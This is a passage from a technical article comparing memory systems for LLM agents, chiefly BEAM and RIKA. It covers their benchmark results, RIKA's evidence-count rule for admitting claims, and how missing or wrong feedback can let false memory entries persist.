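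BEAM averaged 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash across five benchmarks of exam questions and coding problems. A-MEM, the best of the other systems, averaged 49.5%, and the model without memory averaged 48.2%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 54.6%, 52.1% and 48.6%. Choosing entries by similarity alone lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks where the researchers tried it.

Some of BEAM's lead probably comes from extra attempts, because it tries each task three times and a judge model picks an answer. When three other systems got the same three attempts and the same judge, they still scored lower on the two benchmarks tested. But a randomly chosen BEAM attempt scored only about as well as the best of those systems did with the judge. The correct answers to exam questions don't change, so these results don't show how quickly BEAM would stop using an outdated entry.

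### RIKA: waiting for evidence from later tasks

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, first measured how many stored entries do harm. They froze the memories of four systems partway through three series of tasks and split the contents into single claims. They then ran the agent on later tasks with and without each claim, repeating the comparison five times. They counted a claim as harmful if the 95% confidence interval for its effect was entirely below zero.

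By this measure, 12% to 13% of Mem0's claims were harmful, as were 19% to 23% of ACE's and 26% to 33% of those from the other two systems, which write reusable skills. If the intervals are accurate, chance alone would flag only about one harmless claim in 40. Some of the harmful claims were outdated, while others relied on information the agent wouldn't have when using the claims.

An agent often can't repeat old tasks in this way, for example because the database has changed since. Huang and Ma's own system, RIKA, therefore waits for evidence from new tasks. After each batch of tasks, normally five, it goes through these steps:

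1. Models extract facts, general patterns, procedures, and advice about when to use a procedure. They don't see the claims already in memory.
2. Another model splits the results into single claims.
3. A model checks each claim against the feedback from the environment, such as the output of a database query. It drops claims with no support and separates those that the feedback states directly from those that go beyond it.
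4. A model compares the new claims with the stored ones. A new claim supports a stored claim if it is equivalent or more specific, and counts against it if the two contradict each other.
5. The program updates the evidence count of every stored claim and rebuilds the file that the agent will read during the next batch.

The count e for a claim after batch j is:

eⱼ = eⱼ₋₁ + supporting evidence − opposing evidence

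A directly observed claim enters the agent's file with a count of 1, and an inferred claim needs a count of 3. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks at a database and sees that the column "orders.amount" holds the order amounts. That claim goes in at once. The claim that pending orders don't count towards revenue is an inference from a few records, so it has to wait. Its count might develop like this:

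| Batch | Supporting | Opposing | Count | In the agent's file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

After the fifth batch, the program forgets the claim because its count has been too low for three batches in a row.

Across six series of tasks, RIKA had the highest overall score with each of four models. With GPT-5.4 it scored 0.232 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.183 for an agent that kept its past trajectories in the context window. It was best in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task series.

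The results are less clear on the database series, where the structure of the database changes halfway through. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 scored 0.431 and RIKA 0.351. RIKA led with the other three models, but by at most 0.024. The two-speed admission rule seemed to help. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RIKA scored 0.281, compared with 0.265 when every claim had to wait and 0.225 when every claim went in immediately.

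### Missing and wrong feedback

BEAM needs a verdict on each attempt and tasks that the agent can repeat. An agent that has booked a flight, for example, can't book it three more times to see which entry helped. Without a verdict, BEAM has no target, so the estimator can rely only on an entry's text and what it has learned from other tasks.

RIKA can work without repeating tasks, but it forgets an inferred claim that gets no further support, even if the claim is true. A claim already in the file stays there until something contradicts it, so an outdated claim can survive because nobody has tested it. Past support also slows correction. An inferred rule with a count of 20 needs 18 net contradictions before it drops out, even if a single change to the database made it false.

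Wrong feedback can do more damage than missing feedback. If the grader in the BEAM example had reversed every verdict, the false entry would have received a target of 1 instead of 0. Chance can also distort BEAM's results. If a model solves a problem half the time regardless of its memory, the results with and without an entry will differ in half of all comparisons. These random errors should roughly cancel out over many tasks, but a grader's consistent mistakes won't.

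Three mistaken confirmations are enough for RIKA to admit a false rule. Its requirement that support come from the environment, not from the agent's opinion of its own work, gives some protection. But a model still decides what that feedback supports, and it could misread the same kind of output repeatedly. Thought-Retriever's yes-or-no mark gives weaker protection because the model assigns it without seeing the source text.

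Xiong and colleagues tested a simpler way of learning from results, in which a program deleted records that agents had used several times with poor results on average. When the program judged results against the correct answers, the CIC-IoT agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. The researchers found that the model's judgments sometimes led the program to delete good records.

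Even accurate feedback can miss a false entry. Sam's guests would enjoy a nut-free cake whether or not he had an allergy. If BEAM treated the birthday menu as a task, the task would succeed with or without the false entry. If the other reruns also succeeded, the target for "Sam is allergic to nuts" would be 0.75, again with λ at 0.5. Rereading the transcripts corrected Claude's note about Mt. Moon, but it wouldn't help here before July, because the user hadn't yet mentioned the tooth.

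Under RIKA's rule, the allergy would count as an inference and stay out of the file until more evidence arrived. That would be right in this case, but dangerous if Sam really were allergic. The assistant could settle this in March by asking the user what had happened to him.
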